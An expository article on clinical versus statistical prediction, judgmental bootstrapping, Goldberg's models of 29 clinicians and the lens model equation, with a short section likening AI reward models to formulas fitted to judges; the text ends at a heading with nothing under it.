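# Clinical versus statistical prediction and judgmental bootstrapping

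## The basic terms: judges, formulas and models of judges

Psychologists have been comparing clinical and statistical prediction since the 1950s. In clinical judgment, also called holistic judgment, a person reads the evidence about a case and forms an overall verdict in their head. In mechanical combination, also called statistical or actuarial prediction, a fixed rule turns the same evidence into a number, so identical inputs always give an identical result. The word "clinical" comes from clinical psychology, where the dispute began, but the judge may equally be a loan officer or a member of an admissions committee. The formulas have usually done as well as the people, or better.

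Judgmental bootstrapping grew out of that comparison. An analyst fits a formula to an expert's past judgments, with no record of how the cases turned out, and then uses the formula in the expert's place. (Statisticians also use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated resampling method.) The formula can predict outcomes better than the expert, which is surprising because it contains only what the expert supplied. Developers of language models now do something similar on a large scale when they train a program to imitate human opinions of AI outputs. Whether they get the same benefit is an open question.

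### One applicant, four verdicts

Suppose an applicant to a graduate programme in psychology has a score of 680 on the standard American admissions test, the Graduate Record Examination (GRE); an undergraduate grade average of 3.7 out of 4; and a letter of recommendation that a reader has rated 4 out of 5. Each of these pieces of information is a cue. The department wants to know how well she will do, and the criterion is a later measure of that, such as her professors' rating of her after a few years. Criteria in this literature are often proxies like this one. A professor's rating is itself an opinion, though it is based on far more information than the file contains.

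Usually, a committee reads the applicant's file, discusses it and settles on a score by impression. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, explains why this is harder than it feels. Suppose a rival has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3. Most people would agree that the rival's better test score makes up for some of the weaker grades, but it is hard to say how much. Viable applicants' test scores ranged from 500 to 800 and their grade averages from 3.0 to 4.0, and few judges know how either measure is distributed or how well it predicts success.

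A formula fitted to later outcomes gets the exchange rate from earlier students. The analyst takes people admitted years ago, whose ratings are now on record, and looks for the multiplier on each cue that brings the sum as close as possible to those ratings:

score = *w*₁ × test + *w*₂ × grades + *w*₃ × letter

Each multiplier *w* is a regression weight. Dawes calls the resulting formula a proper linear model. It is linear because it only adds up weighted cues, and proper because its weights are the ones that best predict the criterion.

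The same procedure can fit a formula to the committee's past verdicts instead of to the students' outcomes. The analyst collects the scores that the committee gave to earlier applicants and finds the weights that best reproduce them. The result is a model of the judge, which can be built without waiting to see how the students fared. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed it for situations where outcomes arrive late, irregularly or never. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who must estimate from a telephone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide, and who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. Goldberg's colleagues in this research called the fitted weights the judge's "policy".

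A plain sum of standardized scores needs no fitting. A test score of 680 and a grade average of 3.7 are on different scales, so the formula first converts each cue into a distance from the average applicant, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread). Suppose the pool averages 650 on the test, 3.5 in grades and 3 on letters, with standard deviations of 50, 0.2 and 1. The applicant then scores +0.6, +1.0 and +1.0, for a total of 2.6. Her rival, with an equally good letter, scores +2.0, −1.0 and +1.0, for a total of 2.0, so the applicant wins the place. If the committee had in past years given the test twice as much weight as each of the other cues, the model of the committee would give her 3.2 and the rival 4.0, and the rival would win.

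Dawes called a weighted sum an improper linear model if its weights were not chosen to fit the criterion. The plain sum is improper, and so is the model of the committee, because its weights were chosen to fit the committee's opinions, not the outcomes. The term is not a criticism. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) recommend equal-weight sums to companies under the name "reasoned rules", and suggest picking six to eight variables that are clearly related to the outcome. The plain sum is also a check on the model of the committee. If equal weights predict just as well, then extracting the committee's views on the relative importance of tests, grades and letters did not improve prediction.

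All three formulas depend on people. Someone had to choose the cues in the file, decide that more of each is better, and read the letter and rate it a 4. Dawes thinks that human expertise lies in knowing what to look for, and that people are much worse at combining the information.

### What a correlation of .2 or .5 means

To find out which predictions are best, researchers compute the correlation between each set of predictions and the criterion. This correlation is called the validity of the predictions. It runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement, up to a change of scale). Most of the judges and formulas in the admissions and diagnosis studies have validities between about .2 and .6, which are hard to interpret for anyone who does not work with such figures.

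Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) convert correlations into probabilities in *Common language effect size for correlations*. In data that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1896, the heights of fathers and sons correlated at .40. If a father was taller than average, his son had a 63% chance of being taller than average too, compared with 50% if their heights had been unrelated. The chance is 67% for a correlation of .51 and 54% for .14. The same calculation, which assumes bell-shaped distributions, gives about 56% for a correlation of .2.

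A committee whose verdicts have a validity of .2 does slightly better than chance. Of the applicants it places in its upper half, 56 in 100 turn out above average, compared with two in three at a validity of .5. Someone who watches one student at a time would hardly notice the difference, but it comes to about a hundred people for every thousand applicants placed in the upper half.

A correlation doesn't depend on the general level of the scores, so a judge who scores everybody ten points too high has the same validity as one who doesn't. Errors lower validity when they move some files past others. The general level hardly matters for admissions, because the places go to the top of the list whatever the scores are.

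### Noise and shared error

Suppose a file deserves 70 points out of 100. A judge gives it 64 on Monday and, not recognizing it, 76 on Friday. The errors are −6 and +6, so the two scores average 70. Noise is error like this, which varies from one judgment to the next and cancels out when many judgments are averaged. Goldberg wrote that a clinician "has his days," and attributed noise to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which have nothing to do with the case.

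Two judges who both overrate applicants with warm letters of recommendation might give the file 78 and 80. Their average is 79, and adding ten more judges with the same bias would leave it at about 79. Error that goes in the same direction across judgments or judges is called shared error, and averaging does not remove it.

Noise can be large. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues cite findings that pathologists' two ratings of the severity of the same biopsies correlated at only .61, and that software developers' two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. They also had about 70 professionals at one financial firm and about 50 at another value identical cases. Executives had expected any two employees' values to differ by 5% to 10%, but the average differences at the two firms were 48% and 60%.

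Those measurements needed no correct answers, but detecting an error that judges share requires them. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare the problem to looking at a shooting target from behind. The scatter of the holes is visible, but without the bull's-eye a tight cluster in the wrong place looks the same as one in the right place. The scores of 64 and 76 cannot both be right, but the scores of 78 and 80 look like two competent people agreeing, even if both are wrong. Shared error therefore goes unseen when there is no criterion, which is the situation judgmental bootstrapping was made for.

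Some errors fall between these cases. For example, only one judge on a committee may consistently overrate warm letters. Averaging her own repeated scores will not reduce this error, because it is in all of them, but averaging her scores with those of colleagues who have other weaknesses will. Whether the error counts as noise or as shared error therefore depends on which scores are averaged. A formula fitted to her scores alone will keep the error, while one fitted to the whole committee's scores would dilute it.

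Researchers disagree about whether to call such habits errors. In their book on noise, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count stable differences between judges as a form of noise. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, object that a judge's consistent way of weighing cues reflects goals, values, training and experience, and that differences between judges are often honest differences of opinion. The objection seems right for a question like how much a university should value research promise relative to teaching, but weaker for a diagnosis, where at most one of two conflicting answers can be correct. Pooling many judges into one formula averages away both differences of opinion and errors, without distinguishing between them.

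### Standards that people can apply but not state

People describe their own standards poorly, which is a reason to infer the committee's weights from old files instead of simply asking for them. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist, for example, can keep a bicycle upright without being able to say how. Similarly, a tacit standard is one that a person can apply to cases but cannot put into words.

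Doherty and colleagues give some evidence that judges have such standards. In one study, 42 volunteers from the faculty at Bowling Green State University assigned salaries to profiles of fellow academics, and 40 of them also wrote down how much weight they gave to each variable. The researchers then predicted salary assignments that had played no part in the fitting, once from each judge's stated weights and once from weights fitted to that judge's other decisions. The fitted weights predicted better for all 40. (The comparison was never published in full, but 40 out of 40 does not leave much room for luck.)

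In the other study, forty accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers, each described by 19 attributes, and the researchers fitted a set of weights to each student's ratings. Eleven students later came back and tried to find their own weights in a table of all 40 sets. Seven succeeded, though each had only a one in 40 chance of guessing correctly, so the fitted weights seem to capture something that judges recognize as their own. Doherty and colleagues compare this to people's ability to pick out their own face immediately from a set of pictures, even though they could not describe it well in words and numbers. The students who agreed to return were a small and perhaps unusually interested group, but the same researchers replicated the result in later studies.

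Models of judges do not capture all of the judges' thinking. When 16 managers of insurance agencies rated the files of job candidates, formulas fitted to each manager's ratings predicted that manager's ratings of further files with correlations between .45 and .70. For the composite judge, the average of all the managers' ratings of each file, the correlation was .74. Doherty and colleagues treat the unpredicted remainder as inconsistency, and the higher correlation for the average suggests that much of it was. But some may be skill that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a manager's sense that a patchy work history is a bad sign in one kind of candidate and harmless in another. In Goldberg's view, whether the model predicts better than the judge depends on whether it gains more accuracy by dropping the judge's random error than it loses by dropping valid judgment that does not fit into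 a sum. The lens model equation, from the same research tradition, expresses this balance exactly.

### Reward models, and two answers

A reward model is a program, usually a large neural network, that scores the outputs of another AI system. Its developers show people, called raters, two answers to the same request and ask which is better, then adjust the network until it tends to score the preferred answer higher. Once trained, the reward model scores far more answers than any group of raters could read, and a chatbot in training learns to produce answers that score well. There is no record of how good each answer really was, so there is no criterion to fit. Like the formula fitted to the committee's past verdicts, a reward model is fitted to judgments and then used in place of the people who made them. But the network receives raw text instead of three numbered cues, so training determines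 which features of an answer count, and these may include its length. A reward model also usually learns from many raters, which makes it closer to a model of the composite judge than to a model of any one person.

We can expect a model of judges to apply their standards more consistently than they do, but also to repeat their systematic errors. Goldberg quotes a 1965 book in which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser discussed a proposal to have a computer imitate the way an institution assigned people to jobs. They expected the computer's decisions to be somewhat more valid than the human ones, because the fitting would remove fluctuations in the judges' standards and attention and, with several judges, their individual quirks. But they added that if the judges shared misconceptions about a piece of information and weighted it wrongly, the simulation would do the same. Olivier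 Sibony made much the same points more than fifty years later in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, writing that an algorithm isn't affected by mood and always gives the same answer to the same case, but may also be the product of biased human judgments.

A model can remove the judges' noise and still reproduce the error they share. A formula fitted to the judge who gave scores of 64 and 76 should settle near 70, while one fitted to the judges who favor warm letters will give 79 every time. How much a model gains then depends on how much of the judges' error was noise, and this can be tested. If the gain comes from removing noise, a model should easily beat a single erratic judge but add little to the average of thirty, because averaging has already removed most of the noise. If shared error is the larger part, the model and the judges should go wrong on the same cases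 and in the same direction, and collecting more judgments of the same kind will not help. Consistency may even make things worse once somebody has a reason to exploit the error. A referee can't be sure that a gushing letter will sway an inconsistent committee, but can count on it to raise the score from a formula that always adds nine points for warmth.

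## Meehl's comparison of clinicians with formulas, and the studies that followed

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl, of the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which intensified the dispute. He asked whether a parole board, a hospital or a college should use clinical judgment or a formula to predict how somebody will turn out. Many clinicians replied that they used both. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, answer that nobody can use both when the two disagree. For example, if an equation favors a dental school applicant whom the admissions committee, using the same facts, expects to fail, the school cannot both admit and reject him.

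Meehl distinguished the kind of evidence from the way of combining it, and his question concerned only the second. A psychologist can read a profile of test scores by eye or enter the scores in an equation. A team can discuss a social worker's notes, or somebody can code the notes and look up the result in a table, as some parole boards did to predict delinquency. A formula can also use a nurse's remark that a patient is "withdrawn". Some critics missed this distinction and thought that Meehl was praising psychological tests at the expense of interviews and case histories.

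In a fair comparison, the clinician and the formula predict the same outcome for the same people, and the formula uses no information that the clinician lacks. In the studies Meehl collected, the clinicians always had all the information the formula used, and in several studies they had more.

### The first twenty studies

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each, such as age, the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

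Sarbin (1943) compared college counselors with a formula that predicted first-year grades from two cues, an aptitude test and the student's high-school record. The counselors had both cues, plus further test scores, a personality inventory, a preliminary interviewer's notes and an eight-page form on the student's family, hobbies and reading, and they then interviewed the student themselves. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, but the formula did better for men, accounting for a further 8% of the variation in grades.

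Wittman (1941) shows how far a formula can rely on clinical impressions. Her scale used 30 items rated by psychiatric staff to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. The items ranged from fairly factual ones, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to highly interpretive ones, such as whether the patient's character was more "anal" or "oral" in the Freudian sense. Across 343 patients, the scale predicted the correct category of improvement for about 81%, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists. A staff meeting later decided how much each patient had improved. Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier forecasts influenced these decisions, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

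Meehl found about 20 such studies, depending on how one classifies a few borderline cases. The formula did as well as the clinicians or better in all but one. A critic showed in 1955 that this exception should have counted as a tie, because its investigators had inflated a test statistic.

The score depends a good deal on how ties are counted, and Grove and Meehl count them in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost taxpayers at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But the formula isn't always cheaper. By Grove and Meehl's figures, a clinician paid $30 an hour who reads a personality profile in 10 to 40 minutes costs less than a $30 commercial computer report.

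### Grove's 136 studies

The book annoyed many clinicians and prompted a long series of new comparisons. William Grove, Meehl's colleague at Minnesota, combined them in a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of separate studies. He and Meehl summarized it in 1996, and the full account appeared in 2000.

Grove's team included studies of predictions about human behavior or health, including diagnoses, that were published in English since the 1920s and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction. The judges ranged from people with no relevant experience to medical specialists. The outcomes they predicted included parole violations, business failures and football results. A method counted as mechanical if its predictions were exactly reproducible, whether it was a cut-off on a single score or one of the artificial intelligence programs of the time.

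The team left out studies in which the two methods predicted for different people, because one method might have had easier cases. For the same reason, it left out some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge doubtful cases while the formula had to predict for everyone. The formula could use only information that the clinician also had, and in most of the included studies the clinician had more.

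That left 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The team converted every result to a common scale and took the median difference within each study, so that studies with many comparisons did not get extra weight. It counted differences smaller than 0.1 on that scale as ties. A difference of 0.1 is roughly the gap between being right 60% and 50% of the time, or between validities of .57 and .50. By this standard the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties.

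In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was on average about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction. It substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the higher figure corresponds to 64 of 136 studies. In a typical study, the formula was either about as accurate as the clinicians or moderately more accurate. Clinicians were rarely clearly better.

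Grove and his colleagues had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but they found none. The eight studies that favored clinicians had no subject, profession or other obvious feature in common. The clinicians' experience and years of training made little or no difference to the comparison. The kind of formula mattered somewhat more. Weighted sums did best, and unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. Formulas in which one cue changes the effect of another seemed to have an advantage, but almost all of it came from one very large study by Goldberg. Without that study, the advantage was about two percentage points in the rate of correct predictions.

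Grove and Meehl attribute the eight exceptions to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. They add that this information probably also helped clinicians match the formulas in many of the other studies. If they are right, the extra information had predictive value, and the formulas' advantage in combining evidence is larger than the tally suggests. Adding the clinicians' extra observations to the formula would then make sense.

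### Hiring and admissions

Nearly half of Grove's studies were ties, and the outcomes varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one decision. In 2013 Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues looked only at hiring and university admissions in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They found 25 samples in 17 studies and matched the information available to the judges and the formulas as closely as they could. But the judges knew the jobs and organizations, and often had more information than the formula. The table gives the average validities.

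| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results (faculty evaluations, exams, finishing the degree) | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, the formula's validity is more than 50% higher (.44 versus .28). If an employer placed a thousand applicants in the upper half of its list, about 645 of them would turn out to be above-average workers with a validity of .44, and about 590 with a validity of .28.

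These averages may slightly overstate the formulas' advantage. An analyst who chooses weights to fit one group of people also fits chance patterns in that group, so the weights predict less well for the next one. One sample had only 35 employees, and a formula fitted to them reached .78, against .35 for the assessors. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. The figures in the table use the first correction, which assumes that an employer keeps refining the weights as data come in. The second, stricter correction assumes that weights from one sample are applied unchanged to new applicants. It eliminated the formula's advantage for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse it. However, the gap also tends to look smaller than it is because supervisors' ratings are unreliable and employers only learn how the people they hired turned out.

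Before any correction, the formula had the higher validity in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a sample of 38 students whose academic achievement a group of faculty had tried to predict. The faculty's validity was .74 and the formula's was .54, but a difference in a single sample of that size could easily be luck.

Kuncel and colleagues conclude, much as Dawes did, that people are better at collecting information than at combining it. The practical advice is to keep interviewers to record ratings, but to use a fixed rule to turn those ratings into a decision.

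### The case for the clinician

Grove and Meehl refer readers to the psychologist Robert Holt for the opposing view. One objection associated with him is that prediction is the wrong test, because a clinician's aim is to understand the patient. Grove and Meehl call this "an immoral argument". They argue that taxpayers, patients and insurers pay for good decisions, and that the studies measured whether understanding leads to better ones. They also reject the defense that a therapist wants to change the patient's future rather than forecast it, because choosing a treatment means predicting that it will work better than the alternatives.

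The reply is convincing for parole and admissions, where the choice is between two known options. It is less complete for therapy, because a formula can only rank the treatments and outcomes that somebody has thought to record, and understanding a patient may suggest a treatment that nobody has tried. Grove and Meehl accept that clinical experience produces new ideas, but they doubt that a clinician can predict a person's behavior from a private theory of that person's mind. That would require a well-supported general theory, access to all the facts the theory needs and accurate ways of measuring them, and they say that no social science has any of these.

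Other clinicians objected that averages over many people are irrelevant to a particular person. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a six-chamber revolver with one live round and another with five live rounds. The odds matter to him even though he will play only once.

A person belongs to many groups with different odds, so it is hard to say which odds apply. Meehl, then 75, gave the example of his own chance of dying within the year. It started at the figure for white men his age, rose with a damaged heart valve, fell with a daily five-mile walk and rose again with an enlarged heart chamber. Using every relevant fact would be ideal, but ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, most of them too small to give reliable figures. A formula avoids this by assuming that each fact adds the same amount for everyone.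 A clinician faces the same shortage of similar cases and has only memory to draw on.

Clinicians also know things that the formulas leave out, such as a patient's tone of voice or a story that a relative told. Sarbin's counselors had a great deal of such knowledge but did not predict better than the formula. Much of this knowledge can also go into a formula, because people can code or rate anything they can write down. Grove and Meehl admit that coding loses some of the flavor of a case history, but they argue that the loss matters here only if the lost part would improve predictions, and that the comparisons show little sign that it would.

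Meehl himself raised the hardest case for the formula. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives Professor X a .84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. In that case, nobody should follow the equation. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in it, but there are many kinds of rare, decisive facts, and together they could affect a fair number of cases.

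Grove and Meehl reply that where clinician and formula agree, they are right equally often, so only their disagreements can make one more accurate overall. If clinicians overrode the formula only for good reasons of this kind, and were right more often than not, they would be more accurate than the formula. In the studies they are not, so their overrides must tend to be mistakes. Clinicians remember the errors they prevented and forget the ones they introduced. Facts about people are seldom like a hip cast, which anyone can see and which certainly keeps a man at home. A parole board that makes an exception because a prisoner seems remorseful may be wrong about the remorse, and about whether remorse keeps people out of prison.

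But Grove and Meehl go on to say that a clinician can disagree with a formula without overriding it. Suppose that a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions in 1,000 cases and disagree in 200. In 40 of these, she overrode the formula because she had noticed something special, and she was right in 28. The other 160 disagreements arose because she weighed the ordinary cues badly or inconsistently, and she was right in only 60. Across all 200, she was right in 88 and the formula in 112, even though her overrides were good. If she stopped making them and changed nothing else, she would be right in only 72. Someone who followed the formula except in those 40 cases would be right in 128.

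The numbers are invented, but they show that the overall score is not enough to determine whether experts should ever overrule a formula. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians follow the formula by default and set a high threshold for exceptions. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

Another objection is that clinicians might predict better than formulas if they were told about their mistakes. Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback over 861 trials, and they still did much worse than a simple four-score formula. A further objection is that formulas may go out of date while people adapt. Grove and Meehl recommend rechecking a formula every few years, but point out that a clinician's experience also comes from the past. Kuncel and colleagues found no evidence of a job changing so much that holistic judgment became more accurate than a formula.

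### Why doctors did better in a later review

Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, looked only at medical diagnosis and found that prediction rules were "rarely superior to clinical judgment", which sounds like the opposite of Grove's conclusion. Their review covered 31 studies of 13 conditions, such as blood clots, broken ankles and throat infections, with 46 comparisons between a rule and doctors.

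Part of the explanation is how Sanders and colleagues scored the methods. They measured what share of patients each method cleared of the disease, and how many of the cleared patients actually had it. Clearing more people saves tests but may mean missing more cases. No rule in any comparison both cleared more patients and missed a smaller share of cases.

That is a demanding test, because a method can do better on one measure just by being more or less cautious. Kline and colleagues (2008), one of the studies in the review, followed 8,138 emergency patients, of whom 561 had a clot in the lung. A cautious rule cleared 24% of the patients and would have missed about 25 clots. The doctors' own estimates cleared 67% and would have missed about 160. The rule was safer, but it would have sent some 3,500 more people for tests. Which method is better depends on how many extra tests are acceptable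 to avoid missing one clot.

The same rule can give quite different results when its cut-off changes. Kabrhel and colleagues (2005) compared doctors with the Wells score, a points system for the same kind of clot, in 607 patients. The doctors cleared 73%, of whom 6.3% had a clot. With a low cut-off, the score cleared 54%, of whom 4.0% had one. With a higher cut-off, it cleared 74%, of whom 5.5% had one, close to the doctors' result. Kuncel and colleagues used validity, which compares the whole ranking of cases and so doesn't depend on a cut-off.

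Even so, the doctors overall at least matched the rules in the 41 of 46 comparisons where they judged without seeing the rule's result. The doctors did better on one measure and no worse on the other in 14 of these, and the rule did so in 7. Another 16 were level on both measures, and in the remaining 4 each side did better on one measure. (Level means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is weak evidence of equal performance in a small study with few missed cases.) Grove's clinicians, by contrast, lost far more often than they won.

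In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors filled in a structured form while examining the patient, often with the same items that the rule used. Many of Grove's clinicians probably lacked this help. Sanders and colleagues think the form may have made the doctors more accurate, because it structures how they collect information and ensures that they overlook no cue. The rules were tested at a different time or place from the one where they were developed, so chance patterns in the original data could not inflate their accuracy. They were also fairly simple. Of the 25 rules in the review, 16 came from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting weights to yes-or-no outcomes, and only one came from a neural network, so the review provides little evidence about modern machine learning.

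The studies were also weak. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 to be at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Some flaws favored the rules, because researchers may have known the true diagnosis when they applied the rule to old records. Other flaws favored the doctors. In two of three studies of ankle and foot injuries, a well-known set of rules flagged more patients than the doctors did, but those doctors probably knew that an X-ray was already planned or that they could order one, so they could say they saw no fracture with little risk. In a randomized trial, by contrast, emergency doctors using their own judgment X-rayed 99.6% of patients, and those using the rules X-rayed 79%.

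Trials like that one test how doctors work with a rule, which is how most would use it. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, found 27 randomized trials comparing care with and without diagnostic rules. In most, the main outcome was a decision about the patient's care. Most also had a high or uncertain risk of bias in at least three of the six areas assessed.

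Grove's review and the 2015 one are compatible if the advantage of formulas depends on the setting. The advantage should be small where doctors gather the right cues systematically and soon learn from a scan or a swab whether they were right. It should be larger where cues are many and vague and the outcome arrives years later, as in hiring or parole. Neither review tested this interpretation. Grove's finding that experience hardly matters is some evidence against it, though people may learn little from experience if they don't see the results promptly.

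### Outcomes on record

All of these researchers could tell which predictions were right because someone had recorded the outcomes, such as whether the parolee broke parole, what grades the student earned, or what the scan showed. Without those records, Burgess would have learned only how often his count disagreed with the psychiatrists. People would also need to know the outcome, such as where Professor X spent Friday night, to tell whether overriding a formula was wise.

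Developers of reward models usually have no such record, though there are exceptions, such as arithmetic problems and computer programs that must pass a test. When the model and a rater rank two answers differently, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model corrected for a lapse in the rater's attention or failed to detect a mistake that the rater caught.

Developers can test the model on new choices by similar raters, but this test has a weakness that Grove and Meehl suspected in Wittman's study, where hospital staff both predicted and judged recoveries. If most raters prefer a confident answer to a correct one, a model that has learned to rate confident answers higher will score better on the test than a model that rates correct answers higher.

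## Goldberg's 29 clinicians and the models that beat them

Judgmental bootstrapping is meant for use when nobody records the outcomes, but testing it requires known outcomes. Goldberg therefore tested it on psychiatric patients whose diagnoses were known. He fitted the models to clinicians' ratings alone, then used the diagnoses to compare the accuracy of the models and the clinicians.

### Earlier versions of the idea

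The method predates Goldberg's study, and he did not claim to have invented it. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later Vice-President under Roosevelt, suggested in an agricultural article that a weighted sum could show "what is on the corn judge's mind". Dawes credits him with anticipating the psychologists by 32 years. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic" representations of a judge, meaning that they reproduce the judge's verdicts without describing the judge's thinking, which may not involve a weighted sum.

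Hoffman used these formulas to study judges, but others began to suspect that the formulas could replace them. In 1961 Yntema and Torgerson taught people a complicated rule for scoring objects by size, shape and color by repeatedly showing them all 180 combinations and giving the correct score each time. By the end, one person's scores correlated at .84 with the true values, but a weighted sum fitted to that person's scores reached .89. The weighted sum did better even though the true rule was not a weighted sum, since the experimenters had made the effect of one feature depend on the others.

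Bowman (1963) applied similar reasoning to managers. Like Goldberg and Dawes after him, he attributed the formulas' success to the removal of noise.

### The 861 patients

Paul Meehl had collected the data for another purpose. They came from 861 patients at seven hospitals and clinics across the United States. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and slightly under half were psychotic. All had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire, and the cues were their scores on 11 of its scales.

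Meehl recruited 29 clinical psychologists with varying experience and training. Each rated all 861 profiles on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic and had to place a set number of profiles on each step. A clinician who thought psychosis was rare therefore could not give every profile a low rating.

The task seemed poorly suited to weighted sums because clinicians believed that an MMPI profile had to be read as a pattern, in which the meaning of a high score on one scale depends on the other scores. Meehl picked the problem for this reason. Later research did not confirm the belief, but the 29 psychologists held it when they made their ratings.

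Goldberg fitted 11 weights to each psychologist's ratings and compared the validity of the resulting model with that of the psychologist. Validity averaged .31 for the models and .28 for the psychologists. The model was more valid than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases, or 86% (Dawes later wrote 26). The gains were small, .07 at most, and no psychologist beat the model by more than about .01. For an outcome with a bell-shaped distribution, going from .28 to .31 means that about 60 of every 100 people placed in the upper half turn out to be above average, instead of 59.

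In practice, a model has to rate people whom the judge has never seen. Goldberg therefore also fitted the models to some of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. With half the profiles for fitting, the models again won 86% of the comparisons. With a seventh (123 profiles) they won 79%, and with a tenth (86 profiles) they won 72%. In a separate analysis of the 200 patients from one hospital or clinic, all 29 models won when Goldberg used every profile, but only 62% won when he fitted the 11 weights to 33 profiles. With so few ratings, the weights pick up much of the noise that the fitting should remove.

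The figure of 25 out of 29 is less conclusive than it looks, because all the psychologists rated the same patients and their ratings were similar. A peculiarity of these patients could therefore have helped most of the models at once. The seven groups of patients are a better guide to how far the result holds elsewhere. The average model was ahead in five groups and practically level in one. In the other, which had 181 patients, the psychologists averaged .20 and their models .13.

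### The lens model equation

Goldberg could say exactly why models won in some groups and lost in others, because Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues had worked out the relevant mathematics in 1964. They built on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which the cues stand between a judge and the thing to be judged. One can fit a weighted sum of the cues to the judge's ratings, and another to the criterion. The equation, in a form that Tucker published in the same year, connects the two:

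*r* = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

Here *r* is the judge's validity. The other terms are also correlations.

*Re* (*e* for environment) is the correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum of the cues that fits it best. It is the highest validity that any weighted sum of these cues could reach in these cases. In Goldberg's data it was .46, so even ideal weights would have misclassified many patients.

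*Rs* (*s* for subject) is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model of the judge. A judge who always applied the same weights would have an *Rs* of 1. Mood and fatigue lower it, but so does relying on patterns that a weighted sum cannot express.

*G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and measures how closely the judge's weights match the best ones. Suppose that test scores and grades are unrelated to each other and equally good at predicting success. A committee that gives grades twice the weight of test scores still has a *G* of .95. If it instead weights those two correctly but gives the same weight to a third, worthless cue, *G* falls to .82.

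For each patient, the judge's rating differs somewhat from the model of the judge, and the diagnosis differs somewhat from the best weighted sum. *C* is the correlation between these two differences. It is positive if the judge departs from the usual weights for good reasons, for example because a certain combination of scores indicates psychosis, or because the judge sees a cue that the analyst left out.

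The equation holds because fitting a weighted sum of the cues by regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of them. The judge's remainder is thus uncorrelated with the criterion's weighted sum, and the criterion's remainder is uncorrelated with the judge's weighted sum. The judge's ratings can correlate with the criterion only through the two sums, which gives the first half of the equation, or through the two remainders, which gives the second. The square roots measure the size of the remainders. If *Rs* is .77, the judge's remainder has a standard deviation of .64 when the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

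Replacing the judge with the model removes the judge's remainder. *Rs* becomes 1, the second half of the equation disappears, and the model's validity is simply *G* · *Re*. Subtracting the judge's validity from this gives the model's advantage:

*G* · *Re* · (1 − *Rs*) − *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

The first part is what the model gains by applying the judge's weights without fail. The second is what it loses by dropping the judge's good reasons for departing from them. If *C* is zero, an inconsistent judge whose weights have any validity will lose to the model. The judge wins only if *C* is greater than

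*G* · *Re* / √(1 − *Re*²) · √((1 − *Rs*) / (1 + *Rs*))

The psychologists averaged .68 for *G*, .77 for *Rs* and .08 for *C*. The first half of the equation is .68 × .46 × .77, or .24, and the second half adds a little under .05. The total is close to the .28 that Goldberg observed. (The average of 29 products need not equal the product of the averages.) The models' validity is .68 × .46, or .31. Consistency raised validity by .07 and the loss of the remainder lowered it by almost .05, for a net gain of just under .03. With these averages, a psychologist would have needed a *C* of about .13 to match the model.

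The same arithmetic explains why the psychologists beat the model in the group of 181 patients. Their weights were poor there, with a *G* of only .24, so applying them consistently gained little. *C* was .19, far above the .06 or so needed to beat the model.

### When the average of all 29 beat its own model

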